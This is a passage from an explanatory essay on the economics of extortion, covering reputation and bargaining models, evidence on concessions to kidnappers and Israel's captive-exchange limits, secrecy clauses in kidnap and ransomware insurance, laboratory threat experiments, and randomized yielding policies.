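If one side is more impatient, it may give in almost immediately. Suppose the charity's losses from delay double to 20% a day because its nurse is ill. To keep an ordinary charity willing to wait, the gang must now concede at a rate of 10% a day, so all ordinary gangs would concede within about 30 days. Ordinary charities, still conceding at 5% a day, would take about 60 days. In equilibrium, ordinary gangs and ordinary charities must all have conceded by the same time, so the charity has a 78% chance of conceding at the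 outset.

Abreu and Gul found that the delay disappears as inflexible bargainers become extremely rare. In that case, if each side might be committed to any of many different demands, each side's share is inversely proportional to its impatience, so the gang would get about 67 and the charity 33. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) report in *Bargaining and reputation* that people in a laboratory test of the model did imitate the inflexible types.

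Kreps and Wilson also analyzed a contest in which each side is unsure about the other, and found that it becomes a game of chicken only if both have a reputation to protect. A gang that plans a single kidnapping has little reason to spend weeks proving that it is stubborn, while the charity has more reason to hold out because it expects to meet other gangs.

### Signals before a threat

A target can also reveal its resolve before anyone threatens it. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) compares several of the costly signals Fearon described and finds that much depends on whether the defender can commit in advance to a rule for using them.

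In the model, a challenger may try to take a prize from a defender. A resolved defender would fight for it and an unresolved one would not. Some challengers want the prize enough to attack even a defender they know is resolved. Suppose the prize is worth 80 to an unresolved defender, and half the challengers would stay away if they were certain of a fight.

If the defender can't commit to a rule, a resolved defender has to spend enough on its signal to deter an unresolved one from imitating it. An unresolved defender that passed for a resolved one would have an even chance of keeping a prize worth 80, so imitation is worth 40 to it. The resolved defender must therefore spend 40, even if the spending has no other use.

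If the defender can commit to a rule before learning how resolved it will be, it can signal its resolve with very little sacrifice. Suppose the least demanding visible action lowers the defender's payoff by 1. The rule might require the defender to take this action if it is resolved and to do nothing otherwise. Challengers can believe the signal because the rule prevents an unresolved defender from copying it.

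The rule that minimizes spending may even reverse the usual meaning of a costly signal. If the defender has a 70% chance of being resolved, it does better with a rule that makes it spend 1 when it is *unresolved*, so that spending nothing indicates resolve. On average, the defender spends 0.3 on the signal under this rule, compared with 0.7 under the ordinary rule and 28 with no commitment. An unresolved defender does badly under this rule because it has to spend 1 to reveal its weakness and then surrender the prize.

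It would like to break the rule by skipping the payment and keeping quiet. If it could, silence would no longer indicate resolve, and a resolved defender would have to go back to spending 40. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce the rule. They point to the American DEFCON system, which links threat levels to set military preparations. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Russians would immediately notice any reduction in readiness, and that keeping bombers on alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. Existing systems like DEFCON leave officials more discretion than the model allows.

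A defender could instead stake its leaders' reputations on a promise to fight. With the same figures, a penalty of 80 for backing down would be enough to end bluffing, and the defender would never incur it. If the largest penalty it can arrange is much smaller, unresolved defenders will bluff. Challengers will then test more defenders, including some resolved ones, so war becomes more likely. In these conditions, Sawada and colleagues find that a defender does better by committing to a signaling rule that requires little sacrifice.

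Their results favor revealing resolve because they assume a challenger who is unsure of the defender's resolve is hard to deter, so the defender gains more on average from convincing some challengers completely than from leaving all of them unsure. That assumption doesn't fit every target. In the earlier example, one strong target in ten protected the other nine because doubt alone deterred the threatener. Revealing each target's strength would have exposed the weak ones.

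### How disclosure lowers the threshold

In the models of Kreps and Wilson and of Hwang, a refusal is valuable because it affects what others believe. If others already know how the target will respond, R shrinks, so the threshold falls too.

Suppose the charity has an R of 30 and a threshold of 50 for a demand of 10, and every gang obtains a copy of the board's calculations. The next gang threatens a harm of 20. At a credibility of 0.8, refusing would cost the charity 16 on average and paying would cost 10. The board had planned to refuse such threats to influence later gangs, but those gangs have read the same calculations and will learn nothing from a refusal. The charity therefore does better to pay, and its threshold, which was 50 only while the calculations were secret, falls to the one-shot figure of 12.5.

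If only some of the later gangs have seen the calculations, the charity keeps part of its R. The table assumes that R falls in proportion to the share of later gangs that know, and that each unit of harm costs 0.11 to prepare.

| Later gangs that know the calculations | R | Threshold | Profit from a threat at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 50 | 4.5 |
| Half | 15 | 31.3 | 6.6 |
| Nine in ten | 3 | 16.3 | 8.2 |
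| All | 0 | 12.5 | 8.6 |

A leak therefore harms the charity twice, by showing the gang how large a threat to make and by making a smaller threat sufficient. A gang that finds an old copy of the minutes and threatens 50 will succeed, but it will spend about four times as much as it needed to.

R may survive if the gangs don't know what the other gangs know. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that a reputation can still work when every competitor knows the store's true payoffs, provided that each is unsure whether the others know them. Each gang might have a stolen copy of the minutes and still expect the charity to refuse, because the charity would want to impress any gangs that had no copy. Publishing the minutes in a newspaper would remove this protection, since every gang would know that the others had seen them.

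A published threshold might also hold if the threats have no foreseeable end. Every gang might expect the charity to refuse anything below 50 as long as it has always done so, and to pay every demand once it has broken the rule. A single lapse would then be very expensive, even though everyone already knew the charity's preferences. But this arrangement depends entirely on shared expectations, so it could collapse in the same way as the exchange-rate rules discussed earlier.

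The damage from a payment depends on what the gangs believed beforehand. If they thought the charity might be an absolute refuser, paying to avert even an enormous harm would show that it wasn't and could reduce R to zero. If they already assumed it had a threshold between 0 and 100, yielding to a threat of 90 would rule out only the top tenth of the range, and the charity could still be known for refusing threats of 40. Yielding to a threat of 20 would rule out four fifths. A charity that claims it will never pay may therefore lose more by paying once than one that admits it has a limit but keeps the figure secret.

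A charity whose threshold has become known could try to make it uncertain again, perhaps by replacing its board. Gangs would then have to estimate what the new members would do, and would again learn from each refusal. The new board might have to refuse several threats, and bear the harm, before the gangs believed that anything had changed.

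## What do kidnapping, ransomware and experiments show?

If threateners learn from each payment to expect another, hostage-takings should become more common after governments make concessions. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this by sorting countries into three groups by how often they conceded to kidnappers. Their statistical model of kidnapping numbers allows the pattern to change at particular dates. They estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

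These figures give a rough idea of what a policy of refusing is worth. Suppose a government that never conceded would suffer 10 kidnappings a year, with a loss of 10 from each. On the more recent estimates, conceding regularly would add 6.4 to 8.7 kidnappings a year, so the policy is worth between 64 and 87 a year. The R for a single refusal is probably much smaller, because kidnappers form their expectations from many cases. The countries that conceded most may also have differed in other ways, such as having more citizens working near armed groups.

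Refusing does not stop kidnappings altogether. The United States had more kidnapping victims than any other country in the years after 2001, despite its policy of refusing. Sandler argued that there would have been many more if it had paid. Some groups wanted publicity, and others made their demands to a different government, so the American policy gave them little reason to avoid kidnapping Americans.

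### Does negotiating encourage more violence?

*Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011) covers 1,052 kidnappings, 273 aircraft hijackings and 123 sieges in 125 countries and regions between 1978 and 2005. Somebody negotiated with the hostage-takers in about a third of cases, and the hostage-takers got at least part of what they wanted in 16%.

Arin and colleagues did not separate governments that had promised to refuse from those that had not, so we can't tell from these figures how often governments broke their promises. There is a hint in the data for Colombia, which they cite as a country that outlawed all contact with hostage-takers, because somebody still negotiated in 38 of its 150 incidents. But some of those negotiators may have been families or companies, and the ban may not have covered the whole period.

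To measure violence, they added up the incidents, deaths and hostages in each country each year and took the logarithm of the total plus one. They compared each country with itself over time and allowed for worldwide changes from year to year. Because violence can lead to negotiations as well as result from them, they also used data from earlier years to separate the two effects. They estimated that a country that negotiated in 43% of incidents instead of 33% would have a total about 10% higher.

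They concluded that failed negotiations encourage more violence than successful ones. A 1% rise in the negotiation rate raised their index by 0.72%, while a 1% rise in the success rate raised it by 0.37%. This comparison is misleading because successes were half as common as negotiations, so a 1% rise in the success rate is half as many percentage points. The estimated effects per percentage point are almost the same.

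Their better evidence is that the success rate was no longer statistically significant when they included both rates in one calculation. Whether anyone negotiated at all seemed to be what mattered. Hostage-takers may see agreeing to talk as a sign that the target can be made to give in, even if it ultimately concedes nothing.

They found no sign that groups turned to bombings and other attacks when governments refused to negotiate, or that one country's negotiations affected violence in others. But their results for individual countries conflicted. In monthly data, more negotiation led to more violence in Iraq and Lebanon but less in Colombia. More *successful* negotiation led to more violence in Iraq and Colombia but less in Lebanon. Hostage-takers succeeded only 8 times in Iraq and 12 times in each of the other two countries, so a few incidents could have produced these differences.

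### When the moderates leave

Violence can also rise after a concession even if nobody has learned anything about the government's threshold. *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, by the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita, starts with cases in which killings increased after a political settlement. The Basque separatist group ETA killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977. Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy in 1978, and ETA killed 235 people between 1978 and 1980. Palestinian attacks killed more people in the four years after the 1993 Oslo agreement than in the 15 years before it.

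He argues that this happens because moderates accept the concession and stop fighting, which leaves the extremists in charge. Suppose the moderates in a movement want 20 attacks a year, the extremists want 80, and the two factions have equal influence, so the movement carries out 50. If the moderates leave, the extremists can carry out 80, unless they lose too much of the movement's money and weapons.

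A government might still want to make the concession, because former members can help it find the remaining ones. If their help raised its chance of defeating the movement from 10% to 25% a year, the conflict would last four years on average instead of ten, with 320 attacks in total instead of 500. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, this help also gives the government a reason to keep its promises, because the former members can withdraw it if the government breaks them.

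If this explains most of the rise in violence, statistical studies exaggerate R. A government that refused a settlement would keep the moderates inside the movement, but it would not teach other groups anything. The explanation fits political settlements better than ransoms, since a gang doesn't usually lose its moderates when it collects a ransom. It also doesn't easily explain Arin and colleagues' finding that negotiations were linked to more violence whether or not they succeeded, because moderates have no reason to leave when the government has conceded nothing.

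### Israel's secret limits

Israel has a secret official document about how much to concede for captives. In July 2008, Defense Minister Ehud Barak set up a committee under Meir Shamgar, a former president of the Supreme Court, to recommend principles for negotiating over captives. According to The Jerusalem Post, the government delayed publicizing the recommendations until it had made a deal for Gilad Schalit, a soldier held in Gaza. In October 2011, it exchanged 1,027 Palestinian prisoners for him. The committee submitted its secret report in January 2012, and according to CTV News, Barak said Israel had "no choice but to overhaul the rules."

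The full report is still classified, but journalists have described parts of it. Ynet's *Conclusions stashed away* describes maximum exchange rates, including one prisoner for a body. For the two living Israelis and two soldiers' bodies that Hamas held at the time, the limit would have been about 6 to 10 prisoners. To release more, a prime minister would have needed approval from the government and parliament, and a vote of the full parliament would have required 90 of its 120 members.

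These limits are reservation prices because they apply to the demand. For any demand above the limit, the capitulation threshold would be infinite unless politicians overrode the rule. The override is an escape clause like the central bank's, but its use would depend on how many politicians the public could persuade, not on how much harm the captives faced. The committee wanted to protect leaders from public pressure, which captors try to increase by releasing information about their captives.

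Israel never adopted the limits recommended in the secret report, and its real limit has been far higher. The State Comptroller of Israel's *Prime Minister's Office Engagement with the Coordinator for Captives and Missing Persons* (2023) records that the security cabinet heard the recommendations in June 2014 but that no government body ever made a decision about them.

A campaign group, the Movement for Quality Government in Israel, went to court to have the report published. According to *IDF warns* (Harel, 2018), the chief military censor, Ariella Ben Avraham, told the court that publication would almost certainly hurt efforts to recover the captives and "may force us to pay a steeper price." Asked whether she would still object if Israel were not trying to recover anyone, she said yes, although the reasons she gave concerned the captives Hamas then held.

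It is not obvious why publishing such low limits would lead Hamas to demand more. The report may contain more than the limits. If Hamas knew which votes a prime minister needed for an exception, it could direct its pressure at the right politicians. Hamas might also learn how far the government had departed from its own experts' advice, and conclude that the government was easy to pressure. By the time the censor testified, Hamas could probably have read the main figures in the press, so secrecy could only have protected the details and prevented official confirmation.

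Some Israeli politicians would prefer a public limit. In November 2025, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the committee's recommendations again, arguing that the exchanges made during the Gaza war would encourage kidnappings. Newsmax's *Netanyahu Revives Plan to Limit Prisoner Exchanges* (2025) also quotes the cabinet secretary's claim that an existing law had worked and had kept eight prisoners out of the latest deal. Parliament passed that law, which forbids the release of certain murderers, after Hamas kidnapped three teenagers in 2014. His account suggests that a public law can rule out particular concessions, but it doesn't establish whether Hamas accepted less overall or simply chose eight other prisoners.

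A year later, Tzvika Mor, a new member of parliament whose son had been held hostage in Gaza for 738 days, introduced a bill to limit exchanges to one prisoner per captive, or up to five in wartime. The bill would also exclude prisoners "with blood on their hands" from exchanges, according to JNS's *Father of freed hostage files Knesset bill limiting terrorist releases* (2026).

Supporters of a limit have tried to pass it when no current captive would suffer from it. Israel National News' *Smotrich demands Cabinet discussion on legislation to address kidnapping threat* quotes Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich as saying the moment was right because Israel's enemies held no living hostage. In 2017, families of captives had said the government promised not to adopt the report while anyone remained in enemy hands. Both positions reflect time-inconsistency. Yoav Gallant, then a minister, objected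 that Israel's limits on itself would not bind the other side, and that a captive might never come home.

Tzur Goldin, whose brother's body Hamas held, studied Israel's approach to hostages using government documents and interviews with Israeli and American officials. According to Israel National News' *Tzur Goldin*, he found that for nine years Israel tried to make hostages seem less valuable by signaling that it would concede little for them. Meanwhile, Hamas taught the public in Gaza that hostage-taking worked. In the agreements after the October 2023 attack, Israel released 4,094 prisoners and detainees, 450 of whom were serving life sentences.

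Goldin's account fits the view that claiming a low limit doesn't persuade anyone who remembers that Israel once gave up 1,027 prisoners. But the account covers only one country, and Goldin has a strong personal stake. Goldin also criticizes Israel for putting too little pressure on Hamas. At least 677 convicted prisoners went free in those years for unrelated reasons, and Israel did not make reconstruction or Qatari funding conditional on the return of the captives. A firmer policy on those matters might have changed the outcome even if Israel's apparent limit had stayed the same.

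### Why kidnap insurance is secret

Companies and charities that send people to dangerous places can buy insurance that reimburses a ransom. Hamilton's *Kidnap & Ransom Insurance* covers up to $25 million per incident, however many people are kidnapped. Customers must have assets worth more than the coverage limit, because the customer pays the ransom first and then claims the money back.

Reimbursement makes paying easier, as it does with ransomware insurance. A charity with a $5 million policy might lose almost nothing by meeting a $1 million demand, and a gang that knew about the policy would have a good first estimate of the most the charity would pay.

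Hamilton therefore requires, as a condition of the policy, that as few people as possible know about it. Insurers already demanded secrecy in 1988, when they told the Los Angeles Times (*Kidnap Policies Bring Insurers King's Ransoms*) that every policy contained a clause canceling the cover if an insured person disclosed it. A policy might protect every employee while only a few executives and lawyers knew it existed.

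Insurers might find such a clause hard to enforce. The standard American form, introduced in 2002 and revised in 2012, requires customers to make "every reasonable effort not to divulge the existence of this insurance." Harrington points out in *In confidence, but how strict?* that the form doesn't clearly define a breach or specify the consequences. An insurer that abandoned a hostage because an executive had revealed the policy would face a public outcry. The clause probably works mainly by reminding people to be careful.

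Keeping the insurance policy secret from employees also helps after a kidnapping. Anja Shortland, an economist who studies the ransom business, explains in *Held to ransom* (2019) that a hostage who doesn't know about it is less likely to involve the employer. The kidnappers may then deal with someone who seems poor, such as the hostage's family or a struggling subsidiary. The hostage can't reveal the policy under torture and doesn't have to lie convincingly about it.

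In theory, insurance could be worth buying even if kidnappers knew about it. *Kidnap insurance and its impact on kidnapping outcomes* (Fink and Pingle, 2014) models a family and a kidnapper who both have complete knowledge, and finds that a family that dislikes risk benefits from insurance as long as it doesn't make a kidnapping too much more likely. Suppose a kidnapping costs an uninsured family 100 and has a 1% chance of happening each year, which a secrecy clause is meant to keep from rising. If insurance raises the chance to 1.5% without changing the ransom, a fair premium rises from 1 to 1.5. The family should still buy it if avoiding a sudden loss of 100 is worth the extra 0.5.

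No one in this literature compares companies whose policies leaked with similar companies whose policies stayed secret. The case for the clause rests on the insurers' reasoning and on their having kept it for decades. Insurers have a direct interest in getting this right, since they pay when a customer becomes a target, but they might also keep a harmless habit they had never tested.

### Negotiating down to a false limit

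A gang has no reason to believe a stated limit, so kidnap negotiators try to make offers that lead it to infer a low one. Circuit Magazine's *Understanding Ransom Demands* advises them to wait until the kidnappers have lowered their first demand, then raise their own offer by smaller and smaller amounts. It also recommends offering odd sums, which look like money a family has struggled to collect.

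Suppose the charity would pay up to $50,000 for its nurse. It offers $10,000, then $14,000, $16,000, $17,000 and $17,500. Each increase is half the previous one, so the offers seem to be approaching a limit of $18,000. If the gang spends $1,500 a week on guards and food, and each new offer takes a week, it would lose $500 by waiting for the offer to rise from $16,000 to $17,000. It should settle for $16,000, less than a third of the charity's real limit.

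Shortland says negotiators call this process "wringing the towel dry". The kidnappers apply pressure until the extra money no longer covers the cost of holding the hostage. She advises against ever raising an offer in response to violence or threats, because the kidnappers will then repeat and escalate them. A charity that offered another $5,000 whenever the gang made the nurse scream would teach the gang to hurt her. This resembles the search for a threshold described earlier, except that the gang increases the harm within a single kidnapping.

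If shrinking offers were painless to make, they would be weak evidence that a family is running out of money, because a rich family could make them too. Shortland's chapter *The Price of a Life* explains that kidnappers release a hostage only when they believe they have extracted everything available. To convince them, the family has to act in ways that are deeply distressing, such as refusing more money while someone they love begs for help. A family that could easily pay would find this hard to keep up for weeks, which makes refusal more believable.

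The method therefore protects future targets partly by leaving the current hostage worse off. Shortland thinks the final ransom should leave the kidnappers with no profit, so that nobody else enters the business. She cites pirates in the Niger Delta who for many years returned hostages safely within a week for about $10,000. Somali pirates had also hijacked a few ships a year for decades, releasing the hostages after some months for low six-figure sums. She writes in The Conversation that when nervous negotiators offered millions to speed up the process, hijackings increased until they threatened world trade.

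The two cases fit the argument, but they do not isolate the effect of ransoms. Somalia and the Niger Delta differed in many other ways, and while higher ransoms may have helped piracy grow, the growth of piracy could also have raised ransoms. By 2011, average captivity in Somalia had reached about eight months, so the larger payments had stopped bringing quick releases.

A single insurer has too little reason to hold ransoms down, because most of the damage from a large payment falls on other insurers' customers. *Governing Kidnap for Ransom*, also by Shortland, describes how insurers at Lloyd's of London developed a private system of rules to address this problem. In the law firm example's terms, the rules make each insurer act as though it cared about the whole group's R, not just its own share.

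### When the law forbids paying

The law prevents insurers from helping to pay ransoms to designated terrorist groups. According to Shortland, this has left the negotiations to government officials, some of whom have agreed to pay millions of dollars. The rule was meant to make payment impossible, but it removed the negotiators with the most experience of keeping ransoms low and left governments able to pay.

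She treats the poor results as evidence that private negotiators do better. But terrorists and criminals want different things, which weakens the comparison. A terrorist group may gain publicity by killing a hostage, while a criminal gang that does so loses its income. Kidnappers also know that governments have far more money than most families.

Shortland explains that in many dangerous areas, companies avoid kidnappings by paying whoever controls the territory, often indirectly through guards, hotels or local business partners. Sanctions make such arrangements with terrorist groups almost impossible. Kidnapping may then be the only way for a group to profit from foreigners in its territory. So even if kidnappers believed the ban completely, it would not lower the number of kidnappings as much as a simple model predicts.

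### Ransomware is harder to keep quiet

Ransomware attackers can search a company's network for its insurance policy and accounts, while a kidnapper has to rely on the hostage's clothes, job and answers. Companies have responded by copying the kidnap insurers' secrecy clause into cyber insurance, where it works less well, as Harrington explains.

Kidnap cover usually has its own policy, which a company can keep secret. Ransomware cover is often one part of a general cyber policy, and customers and suppliers may demand proof of that policy before they do business. Some secrecy clauses apply to the whole policy, so a company that follows them strictly could be unable to tell its partners about cover unrelated to ransoms. Harrington suggests putting extortion cover in a separate policy. Once most large companies carry cyber insurance, an attacker can assume that a large company is insured without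 finding any document.

Cyber insurers also haven't agreed on how to negotiate. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute, and King's College London brought together 25 underwriters, brokers, advisers and negotiators from kidnap and cyber insurance. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* reports that kidnap insurers, who have sold policies since the 1930s, had developed shared rules for limiting ransoms. Cyber insurers had no agreed best practice and had not identified tactics for reducing ransoms, especially when the attackers had copied the victim's data.

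The participants were describing their own industries, and a workshop of this size can't measure how much money the rules save. They agreed that cyber insurers could not simply adopt the kidnap negotiators' methods. One likely reason is that a kidnapper who releases a hostage no longer has her, while a gang that accepts a ransom for stolen files can keep a copy. In the earlier rule, this means that q, the risk of harm after payment, is higher for data, so paying is worth less.

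How much ransomware victims pay seems to depend heavily on whether they need the attackers' help. In 481 attacks reported to police between 2019 and 2023, victims whose backups could restore everything paid much less often than others, and attackers offered them fewer discounts. A good backup reduces H, so it protects a company even if the gang knows its exact threshold.

In the same records and in transcripts of 237 negotiations, victims were more likely to pay after a high first demand followed by a large discount than after a low fixed price. Gangs ask more from companies with higher revenues and offer discounts only after a company has started to negotiate, so the victims who receive one are already more likely than average to pay. The pattern therefore doesn't show that high demands make victims more willing to pay.

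### Threats in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by setting the stakes and deciding at random who may make threats. For *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) recruited 294 people at Virginia Tech to play a game in which two players divide $20 of real money. In one version, the first player can share, taking $9 and leaving $11, or grab $19 and leave $1. If the first player grabs, the second can accept the $1 or punish, which leaves both with nothing.

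The first player is the target and the second is the threatener. Sharing costs the target $10, and punishment after grabbing costs it $19, so D is 10, H is 19, and the critical risk is 10/19, or about 53%. The execution cost, e, is the $1 that the second player gives up. In the other versions, e rises to as much as $5 and H falls to $15, which raises the critical risk to 67%.

The researchers ran 16 sessions of 20 rounds, with new partners each round. In half the sessions, the second player could send the first player a written message before the game. Standard theory predicts that messages will make no difference, because a second player who cares only about money will always accept, and the first player will know it.

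| Execution cost | Critical risk | Shared without messages | Shared with messages | Grabs punished, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 53% | 68% | 85% | 50% |
| $2 | 56% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| $3 | 59% | 35% | 63% | 31% |
| $4 | 63% | 14% | 35% | 24% |
| $5 | 67% | 8% | 25% | 20% |

Messages increased sharing in every version. Slightly more than half were threats. First players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. Second players who had made a threat were also more likely to punish a grab, doing so 43% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had written something else.

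Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute this to anger. A person who makes a threat expects the other player to share, and is more frustrated when the other player grabs instead. In their model, the wish to punish grows with this disappointment, the other player's potential loss and the person's tendency to anger. The disappointment is $10 in every version. For punishing to be worthwhile, the tendency to anger would have to be about six times as strong when e is $5 as when it is $1. The model gives a mechanism for the kidnapper's temper, which Selten's game represents only as a number. It also means that making a threat can make it more credible.

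In another set of games, the second player could write only after the first had chosen to grab, and the first could then reconsider. After a threat, 55% of first players changed their minds and shared, compared with 34% after other messages.

The targets may have believed the threats too readily. After reading the messages in the simpler games, they put the chance of punishment at 60% on average, close to the average critical risk of 59%. The second players said they planned to punish 45% of the time, but punished only 28% of grabs. The 28% figure probably understates the threats' credibility, because the most convincing threats led to sharing, so nobody found out whether the second player would have carried them out.

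The experiment has other limits. Players were randomly assigned the ability to send messages, but they chose whether to threaten. Those who did may have been the most inclined to punish anyway, so the anger model is not the only explanation. As the execution cost rose, the proposed division also became less equal, from $9 and $11 to $5 and $15, so the fall in sharing could be a response to either change. Both players knew all the sums of money, so the game can't show what happens when a target hides how much harm it would take to make it yield. The stakes were also only a few dollars, so the results may be a poor guide to how a family with a hostage would act.

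### Threats that nobody makes

The same problem is much worse in records of real threats. A threat that a gang considers and abandons leaves no record, so researchers see only the threats that secrecy and refusal failed to prevent.

Suppose 100 gangs consider kidnapping staff from each of two charities. The first charity hides its threshold and has a reputation for refusing. Two gangs each kidnap one employee, and one hostage dies. The second charity is known to pay. Sixty gangs each kidnap one employee, and three hostages die. Anyone who studied the kidnappings alone would find that the first charity's hostages were ten times as likely to die, although the second charity lost three times as many people.

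Researchers cannot see the thresholds either. A refusal and a later payment narrow the range of possible thresholds only if the demand, the credibility of the threat and the value of refusal were the same both times, which is rarely true outside a laboratory. A government that refused to pay for a soldier and later paid for a schoolchild might have changed its policy, or its threshold might have stayed the same and only the second threat exceeded it.

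Comparing targets that disclose their limits with targets that hide them could be just as misleading. If strong targets are the first to prove their thresholds, as in the example of the five charities, disclosure will seem to protect targets, even though gangs would attack a weak charity that proved its own threshold. Comparing insured with uninsured companies has the opposite bias. Companies buy kidnap insurance because their staff work in dangerous places, so they would probably suffer more kidnappings than uninsured companies even if no kidnapper learned about a policy.

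More convincing evidence would come from leaks unrelated to how strong the targets were, such as a thief publishing an insurer's entire customer list. Researchers could compare the threats those customers received before and after the leak with those against similar companies with another insurer. They would still need to know which gangs had read the leaked list, and the companies would have good reason not to help them find out.

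## Are there better protections than secrecy?

A hidden threshold loses some of its value every time the target pays or refuses, because gangs learn from each response. A target would be safer with a policy that gangs couldn't exploit even if they knew it in full. Absolute refusal is one such policy, but the target suffers the full harm whenever a gang carries out its threat. Other policies are meant to protect the target with less harm.

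### Yielding at random

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. *Ultimatum Game* treats the game as a simple model of bargaining between people who have nobody else to trade with, such as the only buyer and the only seller of a used car in a town.

When two agents split $10, a proposer who knows that the responder will accept anything will offer almost nothing. A responder who rejects every offer below $5 gives the proposer a reason to be fair, but then both get nothing if they honestly disagree about what is fair. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a compromise in a novel, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for the $10 split. The responder sometimes accepts an unfair offer, but just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it.

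An offer of $4 leaves the proposer with $6. If the responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, the proposer expects just under $6 × 5/6 = $5, slightly less than an even split would give.

| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5 |
| $4 | $6 | just under 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | just under 71% | $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | just under 56% | $0.56 |

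With a fixed cut-off at $5, the responder would get nothing from the last three offers. Yudkowsky also has the responder reduce the probability of accepting by a little more as the offer gets worse, so the proposer always does better by moving toward an even split.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer told a boss before a performance review that the chance of staying would be 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after a formal warning to improve. The rating was average, so the writer rolled a ten-sided die to decide, and stayed. This was well received at the financial technology company, where the writer ran the risk analytics team, but one reader warned that in most other workplaces it would permanently damage trust.

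The boss did not see the roll, but the writer had offered to prove it was fair with a hash, a short code that is computed from a secret number but doesn't reveal it. A charity could do the same with a gang. It would publish the hash, let the gang name a number, and then reveal the secret number. The two numbers together would determine the result, so neither side could choose it.

### From unfair offers to threats

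The same method works for threats. In the game of chicken, two drivers head toward each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. The drivers could toss a fair coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average gain of 2.

Suppose one driver announces that he will drive straight whatever happens. If the other swerves with probability y, the first driver expects 5y − 100(1 − y), which is less than the 2 he would expect from the coin toss as long as y is below about 97.1%. The second driver can therefore swerve 97% of the time and still leave him worse off than if he had agreed to the toss. Her average loss is then about 4, compared with 100 if she never swerved.

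The second driver swerves 97% of the time, however the first driver came to be driving straight. She doesn't raise this to 100% even if he has thrown his steering wheel out of the window, because always swerving for drivers who do that would soon encourage many more to do it.

For extortion, let y be the probability that the target yields. This takes the place of the share of targets that yield in the model of hidden thresholds, so a threat loses money if

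y < (e + c)/(D + e).

A single target can create the same uncertainty as many targets with hidden thresholds by rolling a die to decide whether to give in. It can also publish the odds, because a gang that knows them still can't predict the roll.

With a demand of 10, an execution cost of 5 and a preparation cost of 1, the limit is 6/15, or 0.4. A target that yields slightly less than 40% of the time has no capitulation threshold in the usual sense, because the size of the threatened harm affects the odds of yielding only through the cost of preparing the threat. If a threat of 1,000 costs no more to make than a threat of 50, it is no more likely to succeed.

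The target can still expect a large loss under this policy if a gang makes the threat anyway, perhaps because the gang hasn't heard of the policy or doesn't believe it. The target refuses 60% of the time, so it loses about 600 on average from a threat of 1,000. A target that always refused would lose 1,000, and one that always paid would lose 10.

| Demand | Execution cost | Preparation cost | Highest safe chance of yielding | Average harm from a threat of 1,000 |
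|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 87% | 133 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 40% | 600 |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 9% | 908 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6% | 943 |

The policy helps most against threats that take substantial resources to make. When a gang can threaten enormous harm with almost no resources, as with stolen patient files, the target can safely yield only with a probability close to zero, which is nearly the same as always refusing.

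A fair die also doesn't guarantee that the charity will obey the roll. If the roll comes up "refuse" on a threat of 1,000, the board will be strongly tempted to pay the 10 instead, and a gang that expects this will ignore the published odds. The gang might also commit first to ignoring the charity's policy, an objection that applies to every policy of this kind.

### When the gang's costs are unknown

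The target can calculate the safe odds only if it knows the threatener's costs. If it knows nothing about them, the cautious choice is to refuse. If it knows a range, it can use the lowest plausible figures, so the less it knows, the more often it has to refuse. Suppose the charity thinks the execution cost is between 1 and 5 and the preparation cost is between 0.5 and 1. The safe limit is then 1.5/11, or about 14%, even though the gang's true limit might be 40%.

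A gang can also gain by exaggerating its costs. If the gang with an execution cost of 5 convinces the charity that the figure is 8, the charity will think it can safely yield up to half the time, and the gang will make an average profit of 1.5. The gang can't exaggerate too much, though, because a threat that looks very expensive to carry out is harder to believe.

### When the gang asks again

The odds hold only if the charity rolls the die once per kidnapping and keeps to the result. After a refusal, the gang may call again the next day instead of harming the nurse. If the charity rolls again for each call, it has a 92% chance of paying within five calls.

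Unfair offers create the same problem. If the responder applies the rule separately to each offer, a proposer who opens with $1 and adds $1 after every rejection keeps about $8.33 of the $10 on average. Refusing all further unfair offers after the first rejection doesn't fix this, because the proposer can open with $1, offer $5 if that is rejected, and still keep about $7.20 on average.

The responder could reject every offer until the other side makes its final one, and only then roll the die. But the responder may not be able to tell which offer is final, and people sometimes have honest reasons to come back with a better one. For instance, a seller who has failed to find another buyer has learned something about what the car is worth. A responder who refuses to reopen negotiations will miss some good deals, but always reopening them makes exploitation possible again.

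### Cancelling the threatener's gain

Few organizations could let the roll of a die decide whether a nurse lives. A more practical variant is to estimate how much the threatener stands to gain and make sure it loses at least that much. The target might warn the threatener's acquaintances about the blackmail, or start a lawsuit that costs both sides more than the original demand.

The target can even pay first and make the threat unprofitable afterward. Suppose the gang spends 1 on preparations and the charity pays 10 for its nurse. If the charity then spends 15 on investigators who cost the gang at least 9, the gang gains nothing. The charity loses 25, far less than the average harm from rolling a die to decide whether to give in to a threat of 1,000.

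The charity can do this only if it can still hurt the gang after the nurse is free. It would have to identify the gang, and it might be unable to identify or harm, for example, an anonymous ransomware group on another continent. It also has to guess how much the threatener spent. A blackmailer whose lawyers take a share of the winnings, for example, may have spent nothing. Damage to someone's reputation is hard to value in money, so the charity may do too little damage or far too much.

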